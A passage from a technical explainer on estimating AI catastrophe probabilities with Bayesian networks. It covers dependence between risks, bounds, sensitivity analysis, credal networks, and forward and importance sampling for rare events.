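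A group of risk experts could adopt a similar rule without a market, for instance by requiring stronger evidence for links that greatly enlarge the biggest table. But SciCast also removed questions and their links once the answers were known, whereas questions about a catastrophe decades away would stay open and new links would accumulate. Laskey and colleagues recognise that treewidth would eventually become too high to add more links. They suggest removing weak links from time to time, although SciCast never had to do so.

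## Which dependencies change the probability of catastrophe

Removing weak links, as SciCast's designers suggested, is safe only if those links have little effect on the answer, and that effect varies by query. In the example network, a race makes loss of control (A), misuse (B) and a failed response (F) all more likely, so the three are dependent. Suppose an analyst treats them as independent but keeps their overall probabilities at 0.037, 0.031 and 0.29.

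| Query | With the race as a shared cause | With A, B and F independent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.0655 | 0.0669 | +2% |
| A and B | 0.00247 | 0.00115 | −54% |
| A, B and F | 0.00121 | 0.00033 | −73% |
| C, which is (A or B) and F | 0.0286 | 0.0194 | −32% |

The analyst gets almost the right probability that at least one pathway begins, but underestimates the probability of catastrophe by a third. Nearly all of that error comes from using 0.29 as the probability that the response fails. If at least one pathway has begun, there is probably a race, so the correct probability is 0.44. The dependence between A and B hardly matters for P(C). Using the correct P(A or B) but keeping 0.29 gives a P(C) of 0.0190, which is no better than assuming full independence.

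### "Any of these" and "all of these"

The difference between the first two rows follows from the rule

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When A and B are both rare, P(A and B) is tiny compared with P(A) + P(B), here 0.00247 against 0.068. P(A or B) is that sum minus P(A and B), so dependence that doubles P(A and B) lowers P(A or B) only slightly. The probability that at least one rare event happens is therefore insensitive to moderate positive dependence, while the probability that they all happen is highly sensitive to it. This is why engineers worry about safeguards that share a cause of failure.

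The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, show how far dependence of any kind could move each answer. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max pᵢ ≤ P(any) ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ)

max(0, Σpᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min pᵢ.

"Any" is lowest when the less likely events happen only alongside the most likely one, and highest when the events overlap as little as possible. For A and B, "any" must lie between 0.037 and 0.068, so its highest possible value is less than twice its lowest. "All" can range from 0 to 0.031, as found earlier, and the upper end is 27 times the value under independence.

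If a shared cause makes every event more likely, as the race does, the range of possible probabilities is narrower. Independence then gives the highest possible probability that at least one event happens and the lowest that all of them do, so P(A or B) is at most 0.0669 and P(A and B) is at least 0.00115. The catastrophe query combines an "or" with an "and", and the three marginal probabilities alone restrict P(C) only to between 0 and 0.068.

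### Eighteen risks above 10%

These bounds show how little we can infer about the total risk from a list of separate risk estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts by MIT's FutureTech research group. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

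If organisations and governments add no further safeguards, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest is 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If these means were coherent marginal probabilities (ones that a single joint distribution could produce), the probability of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5% to 100%. The upper bound is 100% because the 18 probabilities sum to more than 180%.

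If the 18 risks with at least a 10% probability of catastrophe were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. Using the published figures for the five most severe risks, 10% for the other 13, and 5% for the six risks outside this group raises the minimum to 93%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the experts never assessed the joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

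Positive dependence can greatly lower the probability of at least one catastrophe when there are many risks, even though it barely changed P(A or B). Suppose a race has a probability of 30%, and each of 18 risks has a probability of 30% if there is a race and 1.43% otherwise. Each risk then has an overall probability of 10%, and the correlation between any two is only 0.19. The probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but here it is 46%, because the catastrophes are concentrated in the worlds with a race. If every risk were a hundred times less likely, the same pattern would lower the probability only from 1.78% to 1.76%. Moderate dependence has little effect on the probability of at least one catastrophe when the sum of the risks' probabilities is small, and not merely when each probability is fairly small.

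The study's 24 categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Other categories cause the rest. "Competitive dynamics", for instance, means an AI race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which is close to R in the example. An "or" over all 24 would count both the race and its consequences.

The means also come from different people, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. Between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk, so the 24 means need not reflect a single set of beliefs. Also asking every expert for the probability of at least one catastrophe from any of these sources would be more informative about the total than any calculation from the separate answers.

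### Weak correlations that accumulate

Dependence can be too weak to notice between any two variables and still dominate their totals. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, compare the sum of N variables with the sum of N others. If all the variables have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the correlation between the two sums is

Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

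With 100 variables in each sum and a pairwise correlation of 0.02, the correlation between the two sums is 2 / 2.98 = 0.67. It is this high because the independent parts of the variables largely cancel out in a sum, while the small part they share adds up.

Cooke and colleagues found this effect in American insurance data from 1980 to 2008. Flood losses in two randomly chosen counties had an average correlation of 0.04, and 91% of the individual correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average correlation rose to 0.23 between the total losses of groups of 100 counties, and to 0.71 for groups of 500. For crop losses, it rose from 0.13 between pairs of counties to 0.88 between groups of 100. The formula would give 0.81 for flood losses in groups of 100 counties. The observed 0.23 is lower, probably because a few counties with very large losses dominate each total.

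Kousky and Cooke point out that insurers rely on large portfolios to stabilise their losses, and that small correlations undermine this. The same effect could mislead someone who tests a risk model's dependencies one pair at a time. Suppose society can cope with up to 14 of 100 possible AI incidents. Each incident has a probability of 0.10 in a race and 0.03 otherwise, and the chance of a race is again 30%. The correlation between any two incidents is only about 0.02. The probability of 15 or more incidents is 2.2%, but an analyst who kept the same marginal probabilities and assumed independence would get 0.017%, about 130 times too low.

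### Dependence in the extremes

A correlation summarises how two variables move together over their whole range, but a catastrophe may depend only on their extremes. Upper tail dependence measures how often extremely high values occur together. It is the limit, as q approaches 1, of the probability that X exceeds its q-quantile given that Y exceeds its own. (A variable exceeds its 0.99-quantile 1% of the time.) If the limit is zero, sufficiently extreme values of Y hardly ever come with equally extreme values of X.

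An ordinary correlation can miss strong tail dependence. Suppose two measures of harm are unrelated except in a one-in-a-thousand crisis, when both rise to the same record level. The correlation between their ranks is 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic amount of data. Yet whenever one measure is in its worst 0.1%, so is the other, and the tail dependence is 1.

A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from how each is distributed. The normal copula, the pattern of dependence found in jointly normal variables, has zero tail dependence at every correlation below 1. This means that the probability of one variable being extreme, given that another is, approaches zero as the extremes get rarer. Fitting a normal copula to the observed correlations would therefore rule out the kind of dependence that matters most for joint extremes.

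Cooke and colleagues show how much the choice of copula can matter. They consider two groups of events, in which each event has a probability of 10%. A single hidden variable influences all the events, and each event's underlying variable has a rank correlation of 0.5 with it. The table gives the probability that more than 70% of the events in the second group happen, given that more than 70% of those in the first group do.

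| Copula | 10 events in each group | 100 events in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Normal | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Frank | 0.14 | 0.001 |

The results differ because the Gumbel and normal copulas make every event almost certain when the hidden variable is at its most extreme. With the Frank copula, each event's probability never rises above 55%, so the share of events that occur in a large group almost never passes 70%. The normal copula's result is 0.90 even though it has no tail dependence between pairs of variables, so a pairwise test for tail dependence could miss this as well.

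In a Bayesian network, the equivalent of tail dependence is a rare value of a shared cause that makes several failures likely at once. Suppose R has a third value, a war between AI powers, with a probability of 0.001, and the probability of no race falls by the same amount. If A, B and F each have a probability of 0.9 in a war, P(C) rises by only 3%, but P(A and B) rises by 33% and P(A, B and F) rises by 60%. As before, whether this rare value is worth adding depends on the query.

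### Testing which numbers and links matter

In a small network, an analyst can calculate the effect of each dependence. In a large one, the usual tool is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the answer changes as the inputs change. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) describes the brute-force version as varying each probability systematically and recomputing the query. Some earlier experiments had suggested that Bayesian networks are insensitive to errors in their probabilities, but the paper describes the evidence as inconclusive.

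Brute force is unnecessary for one entry at a time, because the answer has a simple form. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, give the standard result: as a single table entry changes, the answer to a query is a ratio of two linear functions of that entry. This is the one-way sensitivity function. Without evidence, the function is a straight line, so two evaluations determine it. In the example, writing x for the probability that the response fails in a race,

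P(C) = 0.0516x + 0.002786

P(R | C) = 0.0516x / (0.0516x + 0.002786).

If a race didn't weaken the response at all, x would be 0.2. P(C) would fall by more than half, but P(R | C) would still be 0.79, so P(R | C) is less sensitive to x.

A common summary is the slope of the function at the expert's value. The slope can mislead when probabilities differ greatly in size, so the table also shows the effect of raising each entry by a tenth.

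| Entry | Value | Slope of P(C) | Change in P(C) if the entry rises by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, if R | 0.50 | 0.052 | +9.0% |
| R | 0.30 | 0.082 | +8.6% |
| A, if R | 0.10 | 0.138 | +4.8% |
| B, if R | 0.08 | 0.135 | +3.8% |
| F, if not R | 0.20 | 0.014 | +1.0% |
| A, if not R | 0.01 | 0.139 | +0.5% |
| B, if not R | 0.01 | 0.139 | +0.5% |

The two entries with the steepest slopes have the smallest proportional effects. Raising either by one percentage point would change the probability of catastrophe at least as much as raising any other entry by the same amount, but it would also double the expert's estimate for that entry.

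To test a link instead of an entry, the analyst can vary the gap between two rows of a table while holding the variable's overall probability fixed. For the response, the gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and closing it while keeping P(F) at 0.29 lowers P(C) by 0.0096. Closing the gap lowers P(C) by 0.0050 for the link from the race to loss of control, and by 0.0037 for the link from the race to misuse. Analysts sometimes delete an arrow to save computation, which is the same as closing its gap, so the arrow to F would be the worst of the three to delete.

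### Several uncertain numbers at once

One-way tests can miss errors that compound. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli illustrate this with a disease whose probability hardly responds to the probability of either of two positive tests, but climbs steeply when both increase. They recommend Sobol indices, which treat all the uncertain entries as random and divide up the resulting variance in the answer. For an entry θᵢ and an answer f, the variance component is

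Sᵢ = Var(E[f | θᵢ]) / Var(f),

the share of the variance that θᵢ explains by itself. The total index adds the share that θᵢ causes jointly with other entries.

Suppose the analyst thinks P(A | R) is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and P(F | R) is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. The averages are still the original 0.10 and 0.50.

| | P(F given R) = 0.25 | P(F given R) = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A given R) = 0.02 | 0.0102 | 0.0249 |
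| P(A given R) = 0.18 | 0.0212 | 0.0580 |

Starting from the top left, raising P(A | R) adds 0.011 to P(C) and raising P(F | R) adds 0.015, but raising both adds 0.048. The response entry alone explains 52% of the variance, and the loss-of-control entry alone explains 38%. Their interaction explains the other 10%, which counts toward both entries, so their total indices are 62% and 48%. The response entry matters more, even though P(C) rises less steeply with it, because the analyst's uncertainty about it spans a much wider range.

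This calculation assumes that errors in the two entries are independent. If one expert gave both low numbers and another gave both high ones, like the optimist and the pessimist earlier, the average P(C) would be 0.0341 instead of 0.0286.

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli compared slopes with Sobol indices on eight networks of 11 to 70 variables. In a network built from a COVID-19 survey, the entry with the second-steepest slope had Sobol indices of only about 0.0001. The rankings by slope and by total Sobol index had a correlation of 0.46. Average computing times ranged from under half a second to 13 seconds, short enough to be no obstacle on networks of this size.

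However, their settings would not work for rare catastrophes. They gave every uncertain entry the same variance, 0.02, but a probability with a mean of 0.01 cannot have a variance above 0.0099. In a catastrophe model, each entry needs its own range, ideally from the expert who supplied the entry. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021) applies Sobol indices to the network's variables instead of its table entries, which helps decide which variable would be most informative to observe.

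### Bounds from credal networks

An expert may give a range for a probability but be unwilling to say how likely each value in the range is. A credal network can use such ranges. *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) describes it as a set of Bayesian networks that share one graph but have different probabilities. A query returns a lower and an upper probability, which are the smallest and largest values that any network in the set gives.

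If each of the seven probabilities in the example could be up to 20% too high or too low, P(C) would lie between 0.0153 and 0.0478. P(C) rises with each probability, so setting them all low gives the lower bound and setting them all high gives the upper. The upper bound is about three times the lower, although each probability varies by at most a factor of 1.5.

Other models may have no such shortcut. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) explains that the bounds still occur at combinations of extreme values, but k ranges have 2ᵏ such combinations. The paper reports that, apart from some special cases, exact bounds are intractable even for polytrees, which are networks whose links form no loops. Low treewidth is therefore enough for fast exact inference with single numbers but not with ranges. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal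 Networks* (2013) mentions a method that approximates the bounds efficiently if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are limited.

These bounds cover errors in the numbers but not missing arrows. An analyst who suspects that loss of control affects misuse can add an arrow from A to B and let the probability of misuse given loss of control be anything from 0 to 1, with or without a race. P(A and B) could then be anything from 0 to 0.037, but P(C) stays at exactly 0.0286, because "A or B" is already true once humans have lost control. The analyst therefore doesn't need to estimate that conditional probability to calculate the probability of catastrophe.

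### Uncertainty without a single probability

Ranges also matter for how experts report their views. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in a star is one in six, because one side is known to have a star. Its Plausibility is four in six, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A person asked for a single probability might say one in three, the share of stars among the sides already seen.

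Lohn would record an expert's view as three numbers that sum to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. An expert who states a probability of 0.25 could hold 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In the second case the expert has almost no evidence either way, and a policymaker might respond by paying for research instead of a specific safeguard. Lohn recommends asking experts not only for the probability but also how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't.

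The extra questions take little effort to ask, and the answers could show whether experts disagree about the evidence or about how much they don't know. However, plausibility is a poor guide to priorities, because near-total ignorance makes almost any imagined catastrophe highly plausible. Lohn accepts that these numbers are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities, and that the rules for combining them can give strange and conflicting results.

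In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Dempster's rule spreads any conflict between them proportionally over the other outcomes, while Yager's rule treats it as ignorance.

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
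| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts the analyst considers 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts the analyst considers 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts had read the same articles, either rule would count those articles twice. For that case, Lohn uses a form of logarithmic pooling, which lowers the Belief for the less reliable experts from 0.078 to 0.052.

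## Estimating the answer by sampling

Sensitivity analysis, probability ranges and panels of 50 experts all require an analyst to solve the same network many times, and on a network of high treewidth even one exact solution may take too long. With sampling, a computer instead simulates the events in the network thousands of times, choosing each outcome at random according to the experts' probabilities. The share of simulations that end in catastrophe is an estimate of P(C). The computer never needs a table larger than the ones the experts filled in.

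### Forward sampling

Henrion (1986), in *Propagating Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks by Probabilistic Logic Sampling*, introduced the simplest method for networks that were too interconnected for the exact algorithms of the time. Most people now call it forward sampling. It has four steps:

1. Put the variables in an order in which parents come before their children.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for the first variable, and set the variable to "yes" if the number is below its probability of "yes".
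3. For each later variable, find the table row that matches the values already drawn for its parents, and draw its value in the same way.
4. Record whether the event of interest happened, and start again.

Here are four draws from the example network. Each cell gives the random number and the result.

| Draw | R (race) | A (loss of control) | B (misuse) | F (response fails) | C (catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
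| 1 | 0.62, no | 0.45, no | 0.87, no | 0.13, yes | no |
| 2 | 0.21, yes | 0.07, yes | 0.55, no | 0.34, yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.94, no | 0.07, no | 0.30, no | 0.34, no | no |
| 4 | 0.11, yes | 0.72, no | 0.05, yes | 0.81, no | no |

Draws 2 and 3 have the same random numbers for A and F but opposite results. In draw 2 there is a race, so the probability of losing control is 0.10 and the probability of a failed response is 0.5. The random numbers, 0.07 and 0.34, are below these, so both events happen. In draw 3 there is no race, so the probabilities are only 0.01 and 0.2, and neither event happens. The one catastrophe in these four draws happened by chance, since the average is one in 35. In 10,000 draws we would expect about 286 catastrophes, and the estimate of P(C) would usually fall between 0.025 and 0.032.

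Forward sampling preserves every dependence in the model. In 10,000 draws, humans lose control about 370 times, and about 25 of those draws also include misuse. If the two events were independent, only about 11 would. The modeler doesn't have to specify this correlation separately, because it arises from each draw using a single value of R to look up the rows for both A and B.

Sampling also reproduces the model's omissions. If the analyst treats A, B and F as independent, the model's exact answer is 0.0194 instead of 0.0286. A million draws would then give about 0.0194, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.00014. That standard error does not include the error of 0.0092 caused by wrongly assuming independence.

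### Draws needed for a fixed absolute error

*Stochastic Simulation*, from the same textbook as *Belief Networks*, gives a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality. If p is the true probability and s is the share of n independent draws in which the event happens, then

P(|s − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.01, we set ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05, then solve for n:

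n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,445.

Raising the confidence to 99% takes 26,492 draws. Reducing the error requires a larger increase in draws, because an error ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many.

The draws have to be independent of one another, but the variables within a draw can depend on each other in any way. The formula contains neither the number of variables nor the treewidth, so a larger network only makes each draw take longer, in proportion to the number of variables. For the 30-by-30 grid from earlier, 18,445 draws take about 17 million table look-ups, whereas variable elimination needs a table of at least 2.1 billion entries. For a 60-by-60 grid, the same number of draws takes 66 million look-ups, which a laptop can do in seconds, but variable elimination would need a table of at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ entries.

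For an unconditional query, a few draws can be enough even if they cover almost none of the possible combinations, just as an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. Cheng and Druzdzel (2011) point out in *AIS-BN*, a paper from 2000, that a million draws can cover only a 10⁻⁵⁵ fraction of the combinations in one medical network of 179 variables.

The same draws can also answer many queries. The analyst needs about 41,500 draws to have 95% confidence that the estimates of 100 different unconditional probabilities are all within 0.01 of their exact values. This is a little more than twice as many as one probability requires.

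### Rare events

An error of 0.01 is too large for many catastrophe models. It would allow an estimate of P(C) anywhere from 0.019 to 0.039. For a one-in-a-million event, 18,445 draws will probably contain no catastrophes. The resulting estimate of zero is well within 0.01 of the truth, but the analyst can conclude only that the probability is likely below about one in 6,000.

What matters for a rare event is the relative error. The standard error of s is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error e, and solving for n gives

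n = (1 − p) / (p e²).

Estimating P(C) with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 3,400 draws. The same precision takes about 100,000 draws for a one-in-a-thousand event and 100 million for a one-in-a-million event. In each case the draws contain about 100 occurrences of the event. At a million draws a second, a computer finishes 100 million in under two minutes, but a one-in-a-billion event would take 28 hours.

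The formula for the number of draws includes p, the probability that the analyst is trying to find. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, discuss replacing p with a lower bound that is easy to compute. For a model with k variables, the best available bound is often around 2⁻ᵏ, which can require exponentially more draws than necessary. A practical alternative is to keep drawing until 100 catastrophes have occurred. This never stops if catastrophe is impossible in the model, and Dagum and Chavez note that determining whether it is impossible is NP-hard.

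Sampling only some of the variables can reduce the number of draws needed. In the example, the computer could draw only R and calculate the rest exactly, so that each draw contributes 0.086 (with a race) or 0.00398 (without one) instead of 1 or 0. About 170 of these draws give the same precision as 3,400 draws of all the variables.

This combination also solves the problem of forty shared causes from the section on joining pathways. Going through every setting of those causes would take 35 years at a thousandth of a second per setting. Drawing 18,445 settings at random and solving the pathways exactly in each takes 18 seconds at the same speed. The estimate is still within 0.01 of the exact answer with 95% confidence, because Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of any independent numbers between 0 and 1.

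### Conditional queries

Rejection sampling is the obvious way to estimate a conditional probability. The computer makes forward draws as before, discards those that conflict with the evidence, and finds the fraction of the remaining draws that include the event in question. To estimate P(R | C), it keeps only the draws that include a catastrophe. Out of 10,000 draws, it keeps about 286, of which about 258 include a race, so the estimate is about 0.90.

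Hoeffding's inequality now applies only to the draws that are kept. To estimate P(R | C) to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the analyst needs 18,445 draws in which a catastrophe occurs, which takes about 645,000 draws in total. Evidence made up of many observations requires still more draws, even if no single observation is surprising. If a model has 20 independent warning signs, each with a probability of one half, any particular pattern of them appears in about one draw in a million.

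Likelihood weighting avoids discarding draws. When the computer reaches an observed variable, it sets the variable to its observed value and multiplies the draw's weight by the probability of that value given the variable's parents. Suppose the evidence is that the response failed. Of 10,000 draws, about 3,000 include a race and get a weight of 0.5 each, for a total of 1,500. The other 7,000 get a weight of 0.2 each, for a total of 1,400. The estimate of P(R | F) is therefore 1,500 / 2,900 = 0.52, which is correct. This estimate uses every draw, while rejection sampling would have kept only 29% of them.

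But likelihood weighting is no better than rejection sampling when the evidence is a catastrophe. C is a logical gate, so its probability given A, B and F is always 1 or 0. A draw with a catastrophe therefore gets a weight of 1 and every other draw gets a weight of 0, so only 2.9% of the draws are useful. Because a catastrophe requires a failed response, the analyst can also fix F at "yes", with a weight of 0.5 or 0.2, which makes 6.6% of the draws useful. The rest are still wasted because neither loss of control nor misuse happens in them.

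This problem doesn't arise when the evidence is at the start of the arrows. To estimate P(C | R), the computer fixes R at "yes" and samples the other variables forwards. Cheng and Druzdzel observe that sampling generally works well for predicting effects from causes, but often works badly for inferring causes from unlikely effects.

### When approximation is itself hard

Other methods have trouble with conditional queries too. As Huggins (2013) recounts in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is absolute or relative. The result also rules out fast randomised methods, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised solutions, which few complexity theorists believe. *Probabilistic Inference*, from the same textbook as above, states that the problem is hard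 for any permitted absolute error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so in the worst case no fast method does reliably better than that fixed guess.

A small example makes the result plausible. The formula used earlier to illustrate satisfiability had three variables, x, y and z, and two solutions. We can add a fourth variable W, a fair coin flip, and a gate T that is true when either W is true and the formula holds, or W is false and x, y and z are all true. Whatever the formula, there is exactly one way to make T true with W false. Here there are two ways with W true, so P(W | T) is 2/3. If the formula had no solutions, P(W | T) would be 0, and if it had any, P(W | T) would be at least 1/2. An estimate of P(W | T) with an error below 0.25 would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

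Ten more coin flips can widen the gap if they must all come up heads when W is false but can land either way when W is true. Each solution of the formula then counts 1,024 times, so P(W | T) is either 0 or at least 0.999, and even an estimate with an error of 0.49 would show whether the formula has a solution.

The guarantee for unconditional queries still holds. If the formula in the first version of the construction has 100 variables and a single solution, P(T) is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Forward sampling will estimate both P(T) and P(W and T) as zero, and both estimates will be off by far less than 0.01. But P(W | T) is the ratio of the two, and zero divided by zero is undefined. An accurate ratio requires a small relative error in the denominator, which forward sampling can't achieve for a rare event without a very large number of samples.

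| Query | Fixed absolute error | Fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Fast on every network, by forward sampling | NP-hard in the worst case |
| Conditional on evidence | NP-hard in the worst case | NP-hard in the worst case |

The top right entry also follows from satisfiability, because any estimate with a bounded relative error distinguishes zero from a positive number. For risk models, whether sampling is practical depends on the probability of the evidence or of the catastrophe itself. At 3%, sampling takes about 35 times as long as it would otherwise, but at 10⁻³⁰ it is impractical without another technique.

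Software for solving logical formulas may help. Chakraborty and colleagues found that allowing a relative error and a small chance of failure provably makes counting easier, given an oracle that answers NP questions instantly. They found no such benefit from several other common relaxations. No real oracle exists, but satisfiability solvers often substitute for one well enough on formulas that arise in practice.

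Chakraborty and colleagues also propose a relaxation for decisions that depend on whether a probability is above a threshold, such as 1%. The analyst sets a low and a high threshold and accepts either answer if the probability lies between them, which avoids having to resolve a tiny difference from 1%. Forward sampling suits this relaxed question when the thresholds are not too small. With thresholds of 0.8% and 1.2%, about 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a probability at one threshold from a probability at the other fairly reliably.

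Dagum and Luby (1997) later proved, in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, that a variant of likelihood weighting is fast on networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Huggins explains this condition as a limit on ratios. Each value of each variable has a ratio of the largest probability in its table to the smallest, and the largest of these ratios in the network must not grow too quickly with the network's size.

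In the example, the ratios are modest: 10 for loss of control (0.10 / 0.01), 8 for misuse and 2.5 for a failed response. If the experts made both probabilities of losing control a thousand times smaller, the ratio would still be 10, so small probabilities alone are not the problem. The ratio for C, however, is 1 / 0, which is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism is the problem. Catastrophe models contain many deterministic "and" and "or" gates.

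An analyst could soften the gate, for instance by giving C a 0.001 probability of being wrong. The ratio would then be 999 and the theorem would apply. P(C) would rise by about 3%, which may be acceptable. But for a one-in-a-million catastrophe, the softened gate would produce about a thousand false catastrophes for every real one.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the catastrophe common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The computer draws from an altered distribution Q instead of the original P. Each draw x gets the weight P(x) / Q(x), and the estimate of P(C) is

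(1/n) Σ P(x) / Q(x)

where the sum runs over the draws that include a catastrophe. The average is correct for any Q that gives every catastrophic combination some chance of appearing, because combinations that Q makes ten times too common count for a tenth as much.

Suppose the analyst raises the probability of a race from 0.3 to 0.9, sets the probabilities of loss of control and misuse to 0.5 each whether or not there is a race, and makes the response always fail. The last change is legitimate because a catastrophe requires the response to fail.

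| R | A | B | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.013800 | 0.225 | 0.0613 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.010800 | 0.225 | 0.0480 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.001200 | 0.225 | 0.0053 |
| no | yes | no | 0.001386 | 0.025 | 0.0554 |
| no | no | yes | 0.001386 | 0.025 | 0.0554 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.000014 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |

Three quarters of the altered draws include a catastrophe. In the other quarter, neither A nor B happens, so those draws count as zero. Given the variance of the weights, reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes 87 draws, compared with 3,400 for forward sampling.

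The advantage grows as the catastrophe becomes rarer. If loss of control and misuse were a thousand times less likely, forward sampling would need about 3.4 million draws, while sampling from the same altered distribution would need about 100.

The best possible Q is the original distribution conditional on a catastrophe. Every draw would then include a catastrophe and have a weight of exactly P(C), so a single draw would give the answer. The analyst can't use this Q directly, because computing the weight requires P(C), but can use it as a target. In the example, a good Q should include a race about 90% of the time and a loss of control about 57% of the time, which is why the rough guesses above worked so well.

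### Adaptive methods and their failures

In a large network, nobody can guess a good Q by hand, so Cheng and Druzdzel's AIS-BN algorithm learns one from its own draws. In each of ten rounds, it takes 2,500 draws, uses their weights to estimate each probability table given the evidence, and moves its sampling tables part of the way towards those estimates. It then fixes the tables and takes the draws used for the final estimate.

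Two adjustments at the start speed up the learning. If an observed value is unlikely, the algorithm gives each parent of that variable an equal chance of taking any of its values. It also raises every sampling probability below 0.04 to 0.04, so that rare values appear often enough to learn from.

The tests of AIS-BN used 75 cases on the medical network of 179 variables, each with 15 to 35 observed findings. The median probability of the findings was 7 × 10⁻²⁴, so rejection sampling would have been hopeless. Each algorithm had 60 seconds per case. In most cases, AIS-BN improved on likelihood weighting and an older adaptive method by a factor of more than 100, although it used several of its 60 seconds for learning.

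The 2003 paper *An Importance Sampling Algorithm Based on Evidence Pre-propagation* (Yuan and Druzdzel, 2012) describes EPIS-BN, which skips the learning. EPIS-BN first runs loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange summaries of the evidence. These exchanges give exact answers on a network without loops and approximate ones otherwise. The approximation only has to be good enough to sample from, since the weights correct the remaining errors. Two rounds already gave good results on ANDES, a tutoring network with 233 variables, and going much beyond five could make the results worse.

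| Average error over 75 cases (Hellinger distance) | EPIS-BN | AIS-BN |
|---|---|---|
| ANDES, 233 variables | 0.0029 | 0.0590 |
| Medical network, 179 variables | 0.00080 | 0.00097 |

The Hellinger distance penalises errors in small probabilities more heavily than equal errors in large ones. By this measure, EPIS-BN was about 20 times as accurate on ANDES but only slightly better on the medical network. Its preparation on ANDES took half a second instead of 7.7 seconds.

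The researchers measured these errors against exact answers, which they computed with junction-tree methods. This is why they used the 179-variable version of the medical network instead of the full 422-variable version. Exact inference could already handle every network in the comparison, so the results are only indirect evidence about networks for which an analyst would need sampling.

These methods can also perform poorly when the evidence changes the probabilities dramatically. *Importance Sampling via Variational Optimization* (2012) warns of this problem, although it credits EPIS-BN with the best reported convergence under extremely unlikely evidence. A catastrophe is this kind of evidence, and in the example it raises the probability of a loss of control from 4% to 57%.

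A badly chosen Q can give a wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose the early draws of an adaptive method happen to include only misuse, and the method then sets the probability of misuse to 0.9, loss of control to 0.0001, a race to 0.9 and a failed response to 1. In about nine out of ten runs of 1,000 draws, no draw includes a loss of control. Those runs estimate P(C) as about 0.012, less than half the true value, with an apparent standard error of about 0.0001. In about one run in a hundred, a draw includes a loss of control without misuse. That draw has a weight of around 1,500, so the estimate is about 1.5, which is about fifty times the true value and impossible for a probability. The estimate is still correct on average over many runs, but analysts don't see that average.

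A minimum sampling probability guards against this. With a floor of 0.04, about 40 of the 1,000 draws would include a loss of control. EPIS-BN uses a lower floor of 0.006 for variables with fewer than five values, and Yuan and Druzdzel caution that the best setting varies greatly between networks. For a catastrophe model, it is also worth running the sampler several times with different versions of Q, chosen so that each pathway is favoured by at least one of them.

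### Resampling for long chains

Some catastrophes are rare because they require many steps, none of which is very unlikely. If 20 independent steps each have a probability of one half, all 20 happen about once in a million attempts. Forward sampling needs about 105 million draws to estimate that probability with a 10% relative standard error, and nearly all of them fail within the first few steps.

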